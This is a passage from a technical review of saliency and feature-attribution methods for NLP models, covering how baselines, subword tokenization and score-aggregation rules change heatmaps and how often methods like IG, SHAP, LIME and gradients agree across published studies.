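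Expected Gradients, one of the alternatives that *FRInGe* reviews, averages IG over many baselines drawn from real data. This reduces the influence of any single baseline, and the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the text and its average output on the baselines. *XU-RS* applies the method with 256 training prompts for one model and three sets of 1,024 for another. The scores then compare the input with a typical prompt from the collection, so readers need to know which prompts it contained.

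## How tokenization changes the scores

The scores in a heatmap also depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. In *Ecco*, Alammar (2021) asked GPT2-XL for William Shakespeare's year of birth. The model generated the correct year, 1564, as two tokens, "15" and "64", because its vocabulary has no single token for that number. Ecco draws a separate heatmap for each token.

The first heatmap concerns why the year begins with "15", which is roughly a question about the century. The second concerns the year within that century, and "15" is now one of the inputs that can receive credit. Neither is a heatmap for "1564". To get one, a researcher could explain the log-probability of the whole number:

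log P(1564) = log P(15) + log P(64 after 15)

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses a sum of this kind as its target and scores only the prompt's tokens. Averaging Ecco's two heatmaps would not give the same result, because their percentages are shares of two different totals. If "Shakespeare" had 40 per cent in the first and 10 per cent in the second, the average of 25 per cent would ignore that difference.

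### How words become pieces

The GPT models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains that BPE starts from single bytes, which for English are letters, and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large collection of text into a new token. The software splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order. Common words usually become one token, while rare names remain in pieces. *DePass* (2025) gives the example of "Catalonia", which becomes "Catal" and "onia". A misspelling such as "excelent" can also be split, because it lacks some of the letter pairs that the merges for "excellent" rely on. The model then receives different embeddings for what a reader sees as the same word.

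BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, also keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones. It puts "##" before any piece that continues a word. For example, it splits "ailments" into "ai", "##lm" and "##ents", cutting through the root "ail". A third type, Unigram, picks the most probable split under a simple model of pieces. According to *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026), Unigram's pieces tend to match the meaningful parts of words better than BPE's.

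### Removing a piece or removing the word

When a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, occluding one piece leaves the rest of the word visible. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) includes a sentence in which "unloading" is split into "un" and "##loading". If the software masks only "un", the remaining piece could belong to "unloading", "reloading" or "downloading". The score therefore measures what "un" adds when the rest of the word is present. To measure what the whole word adds to the sentence, the software can mask both pieces.

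The pieces' scores also may not add up to the word's score, because pieces, like whole words, can be redundant or work together. For example, if the model can recognise the word from either piece, both pieces score 0 when removed separately, even if removing the whole word changes the prediction.

Integrated gradients (IG) avoids this mismatch. It moves all the embeddings along one path, so the sum of the pieces' scores equals the score the word would get as one long vector. The same is true of gradient × input, so with either method the software can score the pieces first and add them up later.

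With perturbation methods, the user has to choose the unit to perturb before running the model. In Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution* tutorial, users can mark phrases in a prompt, such as the place name "Palm Coast", as single features. That name is three tokens, as mindfulmodeler points out in *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, but Captum switches them on and off together.

Scores for word pieces can still help researchers study how a model recognises a name. *DePass* suggests that a high score on one piece may show what triggers the model's memory of the full word. This is a separate question from whether "Catalonia" affected the prediction.

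### From several scores to one

Suppose a word is split into three pieces that score 0.3, −0.1 and 0.25, and the only other word in the text is a single token that scores 0.35. The scores add up to 0.80, the model's output on the text minus its output on the baseline. Three common rules for combining piece scores into word scores give the following results.

| Rule | Split word | One-piece rival | Ranked first | Total |
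|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.45 | 0.35 | Split word | 0.80 |
| Mean | 0.15 | 0.35 | Rival | 0.50 |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.35 | Rival | 0.65 |

When a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the pieces' scores can be combined into a word score by taking their sum, mean or maximum. Only the sum preserves completeness, the property that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Suppose a word is split into three pieces that contribute 0.45 in total, with 0.30 coming from the largest. The mean gives the word a score of 0.15, which leaves out 0.30. The maximum gives it 0.30, which leaves out the 0.15 from the other two pieces. Rescaling all the scores afterwards can't correct this, because one-piece words lose nothing and split words lose different amounts.

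Taking the mean also lowers the scores of rare words, because tokenizers are more likely to split them. A word that contributes 0.45 keeps that score if the tokenizer leaves it whole, but drops to 0.15 if the tokenizer cuts it into three. Summing works better for contribution scores, provided they keep their signs. If the software takes absolute values first, positive and negative pieces can't cancel, so the pieces add up to 0.65 instead of 0.45 and split words score too high.

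For vanilla gradients reduced to L2 norms, the model's sensitivity to a whole word is the square root of the sum of its pieces' squared norms, not the mean, maximum or sum of those norms. If two pieces have gradients with norms 3 and 4, the gradient for both embeddings together has norm √(3² + 4²) = 5, whereas the mean is 3.5, the maximum 4 and the sum 7.

Current tools have different defaults. Interpreto scores whole words by default, and for-sight-ai's documentation gives the mean as the default rule for merging token scores. In Inseq, a library for explaining text generators, the *aggregation functions* default to the score with the largest absolute value in a span, keeping its sign. Either the mean or the largest absolute value would rank the single-token word first in the example, although the split word contributed more. The gradient explainers in ferret return a score for each token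 and leave any merging to the user.

The rule for combining token scores may matter less when researchers compare averages. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) combined token scores into one score for each worked example in a prompt. Sums and maximums gave the same overall trend for every method. Averaging an example's embeddings and scoring the result as one unit also made little difference, except for gradient × input on one task. However, these scores were for whole examples, so the rule might still change the ranking of individual words.

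### Markers and punctuation

BERT puts a [CLS] token at the start of its input and a [SEP] token at the end of each text. Classifiers often take their prediction from the final vector of [CLS], which contains information from the whole text. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* reports that one method gave that vector the largest attribution 99 per cent of the time and another 71 per cent. Ordinary heatmaps score the embedding of [CLS] at the input, before it contains any information from the words, so these figures don't apply to them.

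The input-level scores of the special tokens [CLS] and [SEP] depend partly on the software. Ferret's baseline for integrated gradients keeps the first [CLS] and the last [SEP] and replaces every other token with padding, so with ferret's default settings those two tokens always score zero. But when the input is a pair of texts, ferret replaces the [SEP] between them, so that token can have a nonzero score.

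Many researchers leave out special tokens and punctuation. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) excluded the start and end tokens for every method to keep the comparison fair, since its attention weights did not cover them. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* excludes punctuation and formatting markers to reduce noise. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) objects to this practice in studies of attention, because conclusions drawn only from the words may be wrong if the model also relies on the excluded tokens. The same objection applies to saliency scores.

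Dropping tokens before normalization can reverse comparisons between texts. Consider two reviews with non-negative scores that add up to 1:

| | Markers and punctuation | Top word | Other word | Top word's share after dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review A | 0.7 | "great", 0.2 | "film", 0.1 | 67 per cent |
| Review B | 0.1 | "dull", 0.5 | "plot", 0.4 | 56 per cent |

"Dull" has a much larger share of the credit than "great" when every token is included, but a smaller share after the software drops the markers and punctuation and rescales the rest. The ranking of words within each review stays the same, so the change is easy to miss. Anyone who averages normalized scores over many reviews to list a model's most important words could get a different list depending on whether those tokens are dropped. The second heatmap for review A also doesn't show that 70 per cent of the credit went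 to the dropped tokens.

Kamp and colleagues measured how often attribution methods rank punctuation highly. They trained DistilBERT to judge whether one sentence contradicts, follows from or is neutral towards another, and applied six methods to 9,842 test pairs. For gradient × input and two versions of IG, punctuation made up about 10 per cent of the four highest-scoring tokens. The researchers doubt the model used punctuation as a clue, since nearly every pair contains two full stops. They suggest these methods may find the approximate location of an important word rather than the word itself.

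This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out a simpler one. A full stop that appears in every text can't distinguish the classes by itself, but the model could use the full stop's position to collect information from the rest of the sentence. *A Primer in BERTology* cites evidence that attention in BERT's last layers concentrates on periods and commas. If DistilBERT works similarly, a high score for a full stop could be faithful to how the model makes its prediction.

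### Phrases as the unit

Methods can also select different tokens within the same phrase. Kamp and colleagues looked at 1,963 two-word phrases, such as "the ships", in which four of the methods had each selected at least one word. The vanilla gradient selected the noun in 99 per cent of them. In nearly half of those cases, gradient × input selected the article instead or as well.

They therefore grouped the tokens into short phrases with a parser and counted a phrase as selected if a method had picked any token in it. A method picked the tokens that scored above the text's average and above both neighbours. Average agreement was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases, on a scale where 0.5 means two methods have no picks in common and 1 means they match completely.

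The methods agree more on phrases (0.69) than on tokens (0.61), but almost all of that difference may be due to chance, because larger units make chance agreement more likely. Kamp and colleagues simulated random selections, which agreed at 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases. Those figures suggest a real gain from using phrases, but the simulation assumed four picks per text, while the rule that produced the 0.61 and 0.69 picked between 4.5 and 7.3 on average, depending on the method. For a different purpose, the researchers also shuffled each method's actual scores, which gives a better estimate of chance agreement. Agreement with the shuffled scores averages about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases, so the methods beat chance by about 0.03 in both cases.

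Kamp and colleagues used ferret, whose current code uses the name "Integrated Gradient" for a version that doesn't multiply by the input's distance from the baseline. If the ferret version they used did the same, standard IG is the method they call "Integrated Gradient × Input", and their conclusion that "Integrated Gradient" is unreliable doesn't apply to standard IG.

### Sentences as the unit

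In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared scores for tokens with scores for whole sentences in four BERT-family models, using film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. They computed the scores with IG and with SHAP, which estimates a feature's effect by hiding many subsets of the input. To score a sentence with IG, they added up its token scores. With SHAP, they tried both this and hiding whole sentences.

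One test compared two copies of a model trained from different random starting weights. The copies made nearly the same predictions on the reviews and the Wikipedia articles, so their heatmaps should be similar. Another test compared a trained model with an untrained one, whose heatmaps should differ. With BERT on film reviews and SHAP applied to whole sentences, the two trained copies had the same top-scoring quarter of sentences in 53 per cent of reviews. With SHAP applied to tokens, they never had the same top quarter. The trained and untrained models had no top sentences in common in 49 per cent of reviews, and no top tokens in common in 8 per cent.

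Some of this difference comes from the length of the lists. The reviews average ten sentences, so the top quarter contains two or three. Two pairs of sentences chosen at random from ten have no sentence in common 62 per cent of the time, while random lists of dozens of tokens nearly always overlap. For IG, sentences did better than tokens in most comparisons of trained copies, but worse in 10 of the 12 comparisons with untrained models.

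Zafar and colleagues then ran SHAP ten times on each text, since its random sampling can change the scores. Hiding whole sentences gave more consistent scores than hiding tokens for every model and dataset. But when they added up token scores to get sentence scores, the sentence scores were less consistent than the token scores in 8 of 12 cases for the trained models. The improvement therefore came from hiding larger units, not from reporting scores for larger units. A ten-sentence review has only 1,024 possible subsets of sentences, fewer than the roughly 2,070 the software was allowed to try, so random sampling had little effect on the scores.

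A deletion test supports the same conclusion. The researchers removed the highest-ranked parts of a text until the prediction changed, and recorded how much they had removed. Rankings made by hiding whole sentences needed less deletion than rankings made by summing token scores in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) reports a similar result for audio, where perturbing whole words gave much more reliable scores than combining scores for smaller segments.

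Ranking sentences was much less precise than ranking tokens. For BERT on film reviews, Zafar and colleagues had to remove 15 per cent of the text when SHAP ranked tokens, but 61 per cent when it scored sentences directly. For IG, the figures were 39 and 78 per cent. A sentence can rank first because of one word, and deleting the sentence also removes many words that hardly mattered.

In one experiment, crowdworkers classified texts with 10 per cent of the words highlighted. The highlights were based on the average score of each word's subwords, which would have put rare words at a disadvantage.

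| Highlights | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy on Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87 per cent | 62 per cent |
| Tokens | 80 per cent | 61 per cent |
| Sentences | 84 per cent | 65 per cent |

The advantage of sentence highlights over token highlights was not statistically significant in Zafar and colleagues' own test (p-values of 0.03 and 0.10, against a threshold of 0.017), although they call it significant. On film reviews, people did best without any highlights.

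The best unit may also depend on the method. *Tokengeist* (2026) traced the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to earlier parts of 20 conversations. Sentences worked better than words for average attention and AT2, but words worked better for AttnTrace, which repeatedly samples parts of the context. In one set of conversations, using words raised the share of correct sources AttnTrace found by 28 percentage points. Using words also made AttnTrace too slow for large-scale use. None of these methods is among the saliency libraries' five, so the result is only indirect evidence about those.

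### The same text in different tokens

A direct test of tokenization would keep the text and the model fixed, change only the split and compare the resulting word scores. No such experiment seems to have been published. A tokenizer normally produces one split for a given text, but the model can read others. If the vocabulary contained every possible fragment, "ailments" could be split in 128 ways. Two papers test such alternative splits, but they measure the models' outputs rather than saliency scores. *Broken Tokens?* concludes that language models' performance is robust to these splits. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) samples random splits of the same string and compares the outputs. According to its title, robustness differs across languages.

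A new token split can move credit from one word to another even if the model's outputs on the text and the baseline stay the same, because completeness only requires the integrated gradients (IG) scores to sum to the difference between those outputs. If the output on the text changes but the baseline output does not, at least one IG score must change. These conclusions follow from the arithmetic, but the size of the shifts in practice has not been measured.

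*The Query Channel* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect problems when text is split into very small tokens. It discusses TokenSHAP, which estimates token scores by running the model on different subsets of the tokens. Each additional token doubles the number of subsets, so splitting a word into three tokens instead of leaving it whole quadruples that number. A fixed number of runs then covers a smaller share of the subsets.

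Two models with different tokenizers may also have learned different things, so comparing their heatmaps would not isolate the effect of tokenization. *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (2025) found that models with Unigram tokenizers generally performed better on its tasks than models with BPE. The heatmaps of two such models could therefore differ even where both split a word in the same place. Re-tokenizing the input to a single model avoids this problem, but it gives the model splits that were rare or absent in its training.

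## How often the methods agreed on the same text

Changing the baseline, reduction or tokenizer can alter a heatmap even when the method stays the same. From 2021 onwards, several groups of researchers compared the methods by running them on the same model and text. They found anything from near-perfect agreement to almost none, depending on the model, the pair of methods and how they measured agreement.

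### Three ways to compare two heatmaps

*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) contains an invented example in which two methods score the words of a positive film review.

| | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Method B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

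The two methods rank the six words other than "great" in exactly opposite orders. Their heatmaps would still look nearly identical on screen, with "great" dark and the other words pale.

Rank correlation looks only at the order of the tokens. A common version, Kendall's τ, takes each pair of tokens and checks whether both methods rank the same one higher:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

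Seven words form 21 pairs. The methods agree on the six pairs that include "great" and disagree on the other 15, so τ is (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. A τ of 0.1 therefore means two methods agree on 55 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for random scores. Spearman's ρ, another rank correlation, uses the difference between each token's two ranks.

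Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, and measures how closely one method's scores follow a straight-line function of the other's:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two scores for token i, and ā and b̄ are the averages. Both scores for "great" are so far above average that this token outweighs the other tokens, and r is 0.99.

Top-k agreement is the share of the k highest-ranked tokens that two methods have in common. For k = 1 it is 1, because both methods rank "great" highest. For k = 3 it is 1/3, because method A's other two tokens are "is" and "Rashomon", while method B's are "The" and "old".

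| Measure | Value in the example | Average for random scores |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | −0.43 | 0 |
| Spearman's ρ | −0.25 | 0 |
| Pearson's r | 0.99 | 0 |
| Top-1 agreement | 1 | 0.14 |
| Top-3 agreement | 0.33 | 0.43 |

Jukić and colleagues prefer Pearson's r, because swaps in rank among unimportant words shouldn't count for much. That is reasonable here, but one token with an extreme score can keep r high and hide differences among all the others. If the seventh token were the [CLS] marker instead of "great", r would still be 0.99 even though the methods disagreed completely about the words.

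They also found that r was consistently higher than τ on real texts, and took this as a sign that trivial differences had lowered τ. Part of the gap comes from the different scales of the two measures. For normally distributed scores, an r of 0.54 corresponds to a τ of 0.36. On SST2's short sentences, one pair of methods had an r of 0.54 and a τ of 0.35, so the difference in scale accounts for almost all of the gap. On the longer IMDB reviews, the same pair had an r of 0.60, which would correspond to a τ of 0.41, but its τ was 0.28. Saliency scores aren't normally distributed, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that minor words do lower τ on long texts.

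### An LSTM and a Transformer

*Order in the Court* compared methods on a bidirectional LSTM with attention and on DistilBERT, each trained three times on each of five datasets. Two datasets contained film reviews. The other three contained pairs of texts, and the model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another or whether two questions meant the same thing. The researchers explained 500 test examples per dataset with LIME, integrated gradients (IG), DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP, called Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. Grad-SHAP builds on IG, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity on the text with its activity on a baseline. The experiment covered only one of the libraries' five basic methods, IG.

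The average τ was 0.43 for the LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT, excluding pairs of a method and its own SHAP variant. Two methods therefore put a pair of tokens in the same order about 71 per cent of the time for the LSTM, but only 55 per cent for DistilBERT. For some pairs of methods, τ differed much more between the two models.

| Pair | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, DistilBERT | SST2, LSTM | SST2, DistilBERT |
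|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG and LIME | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| IG and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| IG and Grad-SHAP | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

This roughly fits the theory, since contribution methods must agree when words contribute separately, and DistilBERT mixes information between words in every layer. But interaction between words doesn't easily explain the last row, where the average τ between Grad-SHAP and IG across the five datasets fell from 0.82 on the LSTM to 0.48 on DistilBERT. Grad-SHAP estimates almost the same quantity as IG, using gradients at random points between the baseline and the text. Some of the disagreement on DistilBERT is therefore probably numerical error, from too few random points for Grad-SHAP or too few steps along the path for IG.

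Agreement also varied by task. For the LSTM, it averaged 0.42 on single texts and 0.23 on pairs of texts across all methods, including attention.

Jain and Wallace had earlier counted attention's weak correlation with gradient scores against it. But on DistilBERT, attention had an average τ of 0.17 with the five other methods, slightly higher than the 0.11 those methods had with one another, so anyone who rejects attention on this ground would have to reject them too. *Order in the Court* instead rejects rank correlation as a test, and argues that it can measure quality only when researchers already know the correct ranking.

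*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), a longer follow-up, mentions that Spearman and Pearson correlations gave similar results, so the low agreement on DistilBERT is unlikely to be due to the choice of Kendall's τ. The paper recommends trying several methods and having people check whether the heatmaps match human intuition for the intended use. This would select plausible heatmaps, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument it can't show which are faithful.

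### What practitioners count as disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, started by interviewing 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They had different criteria for disagreement:

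- 21 relied mainly on which features came top, usually looking at the first five to ten.
- 19 checked whether a feature counted for or against the prediction.
- 18 looked at the order of the top features.
- 16 compared particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision.

All but one said that the scores of different methods were not directly comparable. Pearson's r ignores differences in scale but still requires the scores to rise in proportion. Top-k agreement is more relevant to someone who reads only the five darkest words.

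Krishna and colleagues used the answers to define six measures of agreement. One is top-k agreement. Three stricter versions count a shared token only if it also has the same sign, the same rank, or both. The other two are Spearman's ρ and the share of token pairs ranked in the same order.

For their text experiment, they trained an LSTM that sorted news texts into four topics with 91 per cent accuracy. They explained 7,600 test texts with LIME, KernelSHAP and four of the libraries' methods: the vanilla gradient, gradient × input, IG and SmoothGrad. They set k to 11, a quarter of the average text length, so two random heatmaps would share about 25 per cent of their top tokens. The vanilla gradient and gradient × input shared 61 per cent of their top tokens, which they give as an example of the better agreement among gradient methods.

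When tokens also had to have the same rank, agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Krishna and colleagues describe this as disagreement on more than 90 per cent of the top tokens, which overstates the disagreement. If two methods rank ten words in the same order but one puts an extra word first, every shared word moves down one place in that method's list, and this measure gives 0 although the lists share ten of their eleven words.

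The rank correlations followed a similar pattern. The gradient methods correlated best with one another, although IG correlated somewhat less with the rest. LIME's correlations with the other methods were about 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were about 0.2 to 0.4.

On a table of criminal records with seven features, the two sensitivity methods, vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad, agreed strongly with each other. So did the two contribution methods, gradient × input and IG, but agreement between the two groups was poor. The split was less clear on text, perhaps because a token's score combines many numbers. For example, discarding the signs when combining them would make the gradient and gradient × input more alike.

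The researchers also used the criminal records to show pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies. When participants thought two explanations disagreed, they often chose the method they considered better in theory (33 per cent of the reasons given) or the result that fitted their intuition (32 per cent). Krishna and colleagues report that, of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, 12 (86 per cent) had no principled way to resolve them. Seven of these followed personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five didn't know what to do. The other two of the 14 suggested measuring faithfulness.

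*Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) applied similar measures to models that summarise news articles. On one dataset, attention and DeepLIFT agreed most, with a Spearman correlation of 0.64 and 75 per cent of pairs ranked in the same order. LIME and attention ranked only 54 per cent of pairs in the same order, barely better than chance.

All these figures come from models far smaller than the chat models of 2026, and agreement was already much lower for DistilBERT than for an LSTM. Nguyen's 2026 experiment used OLMoE, a more recent generative model, but it compared two baselines for integrated gradients rather than two methods.

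### Why two studies grouped the methods differently

In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) found almost the reverse of Krishna and colleagues' pattern. They applied six methods to a DistilBERT model that judged how two sentences were related. LIME and Partition SHAP, which both hide parts of the text, agreed far more than any other pair. All pairs that included IG or gradient × input were in the group with the least agreement.

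Their measure, agreement@k, gives each token the share of methods that place it in their top k, and averages this over all tokens that at least one method picked. For two methods with n shared tokens, it simplifies to

agreement@k = k / (2k − n)

In the *Rashomon* example with k = 3, the methods share one token and agreement@3 is 3/5 = 0.6, which is low because the lowest possible score is 0.5.

Kamp and colleagues note the contrast with the earlier study but don't explain it. The experiments differed in several ways at once.

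| | Krishna and colleagues | Kamp and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | LSTM | DistilBERT |
| Task | Topic of a news text | Relation between two sentences |
| Average length | About 44 tokens | 21 tokens |
| Number of top tokens | 11 | Several values |
| Order of tokens | By size, ignoring the sign | By signed score |
| Version of SHAP | KernelSHAP, 500 samples | Partition SHAP |

Part of the difference could come from how the studies treat the sign of a score. Krishna and colleagues rank words by the size of the score, ignoring its sign, while Kamp and colleagues rank them by signed score. Suppose gradient × input gives "not" a score of −0.6, "good" 0.4 and "film" 0.1. "Not" ranks first by size and last by signed score. The vanilla gradient, as Captum computes it by default, is never negative, so it can rank "not" first under either rule. The two methods can therefore agree on "not" when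 words are ranked by size, but they disagree when words are ranked by signed score. LIME and SHAP both produce signed scores, so ranking by signed score removes words that count against the prediction from both methods' lists.

The version of SHAP may also matter. A text of 44 tokens has more than 17 trillion subsets, of which KernelSHAP sampled 500. Krishna and colleagues found that taking more samples changed the scores little, but some noise could remain. When they applied LIME and KernelSHAP to large regions of images, the rank correlation was 0.90, so the two methods can agree closely when there are few features to hide. The texts in the 2023 study were shorter, and Partition SHAP hides neighbouring tokens in groups, both of which reduce the number of combinations.

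Neither study varied these settings one at a time, so these explanations are inferences. It is also unclear which version of IG ferret computed, so the low agreement may not apply to standard IG.

Measured agreement also rose with k for most pairs, as it eventually must, because two methods that highlight every token agree completely. Kamp and colleagues therefore let each method choose its own number of tokens, using the rule they later used in their study of phrases. Compared with a fixed k of 4, this raised agreement by 0.02 for gradient × input and 0.01 for IG. But IG now picked about seven tokens per text and some other methods about five. In a text of 21 tokens, two random lists of four tokens would agree at about 0.55, and random lists of seven and five at about 0.58, so the gain could be due entirely to chance.

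### Training a model so that methods agree

Jukić and colleagues tried to raise agreement by changing the model rather than the methods. Inside an LSTM or a Transformer, each token has a hidden state, a vector that also absorbs information from other tokens. They suspected that methods disagree because these states become too similar to one another to trace back to individual words. They tested two penalties that researchers had originally designed to make attention more faithful:

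- Tying penalises the squared distance between each token's hidden state and its own embedding.
- Conicity penalises hidden states that point in nearly the same direction as their average.

The study compared IG, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP on an LSTM and DistilBERT, which were trained on four sets of short texts and reviews with five random starts each. The table gives the average Pearson correlation over all pairs.

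| | SST2, LSTM | IMDB, LSTM | SST2, DistilBERT | IMDB, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Conicity | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Tying | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The tying penalty raised agreement in every case. The conicity penalty lowered it for the LSTM on IMDB and had no effect for DistilBERT on SST2, although Jukić and colleagues describe both penalties as beneficial. The models lost little accuracy because they chose the strongest penalty that kept the F1 score within three points of the original model's.

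These averages include pairs of closely related methods, so they aren't comparable with those in *Order in the Court*. On the LSTM, DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP had a correlation of 1 on every dataset. Leaving out each method's own SHAP variant would lower the average τ for the LSTM on SST2 from 0.50 to about 0.3.

The gains from tying fit the theory. A hidden state that stays close to its own word's embedding carries less information from other words, so the model comes closer to adding up a separate contribution from each word. If this explains the gains, tying produces a different model, one on which the methods are more likely to agree, but it doesn't show which method was right about the original model.

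Jukić and colleagues also found that methods agreed least on texts that were easy for the model to classify. The average correlation was 0.24 for SST2 sentences that the model classified correctly after all five rounds of training, 0.36 for those it got right two or three times, and 0.30 for those it always got wrong. The researchers suggest that easy texts contain many clues that point to the same answer, so small changes barely affect the prediction. Redundant clues also made occlusion and IG disagree about "superb" and "brilliant". If this pattern holds elsewhere, a confident and correct prediction is not a good reason to expect different methods to produce similar heatmaps.

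### Equally accurate models and untrained models

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, kept the method and text fixed and changed the model. They added a small classification head with random starting weights to each of four pretrained Transformers of the BERT family, and trained the resulting classifiers on four datasets of reviews, financial headlines and biographies. They then trained a second copy of each classifier with different starting weights in the head. The two copies had similar accuracy and gave the same answer for 88 to 98 per cent of test texts, depending on the model and dataset.

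On texts where the copies gave the same answer, the researchers compared each copy's highest-scoring quarter of tokens using Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in at least one. They also compared the trained model with an "untrained" one, whose head had random weights.

| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 68 per cent | 69 per cent |
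| SmoothGrad | 67 per cent | 64 per cent |
| IG | 56 per cent | 50 per cent |
| SHAP | 65 per cent | 29 per cent |

Two random lists would have a similarity of about 14 per cent, so the trained copies agreed far more than chance would predict, but their lists for a single text could still differ a great deal. One sentence praised a film as a "deftly wrought suspense yarn", and both copies of one BERT model classified it as positive. The top six tokens included "substance", "coloring" and "movie" for one copy, and "heart", "suspense" and two pieces of "deftly" for the other. The two lists shared only "at" and "yarn".

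The heatmaps may have differed because the models themselves differed. Zafar and colleagues regard two models with matching predictions as almost functionally equivalent, and so expect their heatmaps to match. But models can give the same label for different reasons, especially when a review contains several words of praise. Matching labels on a test set is also a much weaker condition than the identical outputs that IG's axiom requires. Differences between the heatmaps would still matter to a company that retrains its classifier and finds that its explanations have changed.

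The "untrained" models had random weights only in the head. They kept the trained model's encoder unchanged, while the second trained copy could have its own version of the encoder's last two layers. An untrained model could therefore share more weights with the first model than the second trained copy did. This may weaken the comparison with untrained models, which seems more damaging because heatmaps from trained and untrained models should differ.

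This helps explain the high scores for the vanilla gradient. By the chain rule, a token's gradient combines the head's response to the encoder's output with the encoder's response to the token. A token that the encoder responds to strongly can therefore get a large gradient under almost any head. The researchers reduced each gradient to its L2 norm, which also removed any change of sign. SHAP scores differed clearly between the same pairs of models, so the models responded differently when words were hidden. The gradient heatmaps mostly didn't show this difference.

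### Errors or different questions

Jukić and colleagues argue that a trained model can have only one importance ranking for a given decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. *Order in the Court* argues that a ranking describes only a small part of a model's behaviour, so many rankings may be equally faithful.

The "truly great film" model has three different but correct rankings, so it is a counterexample to the single-ranking argument, which assumes that importance is one quantity. Two explanations can both be right even if they give the same feature opposite signs. One of Krishna and colleagues' interviewees had seen one explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal and another in which it counted against refusal. The two could have been an IG score and a gradient, which can differ in sign.

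Disagreement is stronger evidence of error when two methods estimate the same quantity. IG and Grad-SHAP with the same baseline should give nearly the same scores, so if they don't, at least one is probably inaccurate. If using more steps or samples narrows the gap, numerical error caused at least part of it. If the gap persists with the same output, baseline and reduction, the methods are probably measuring different things. Krishna and colleagues ran such checks before comparing methods, using 500 steps for IG and 500 noisy copies for SmoothGrad, so numerical error is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement between the gradient methods they compared.

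Each explanation is therefore correct for some pairs, and an average over all pairs mixes the two. Knowing that methods can disagree because they measure different things is also little help to a reader who doesn't know what a heatmap measures.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

The word ranking that most methods agree on can be wrong. In the "truly great film" example, the vanilla gradient, gradient × input and SmoothGrad all rank "great" last, even though it supplies more than half of the output. IG and occlusion rank it first. The first three methods share a weakness, saturation, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

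When two closely related methods agree, the second heatmap adds little evidence. Zafar and colleagues found that SmoothGrad at its default noise level gave almost the same scores as the vanilla gradient, so they had to try higher levels.

Developers can also produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to adjust how much the methods disagree during training. Consistent explanations may be useful, but after such training their consistency is no longer independent evidence that they are correct. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) showed that gradient heatmaps can be made misleading while a model's predictions stay almost the same.

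Jukić and colleagues still consider agreement useful alongside other tests. They acknowledge that treating it as evidence of faithfulness assumes most of the methods are close to the truth, which they could not verify.

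## Tests on texts where the important words were known

Nobody knows which words an ordinary classifier uses, so several groups of researchers have built texts in which particular words or sentences should decide the answer. They confirm, or sometimes only assume, that the model relies on these, then check whether a saliency method ranks them first.

*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gives an example of why words marked by people are a poor substitute for the words a classifier relies on. In a collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of the 13 appearances of the surname "Kolstad" are in the electronics group, so a classifier has probably learned to associate the name with electronics. One explanation method highlighted the name in a post, but the human annotator had not marked it.

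### Spliced documents

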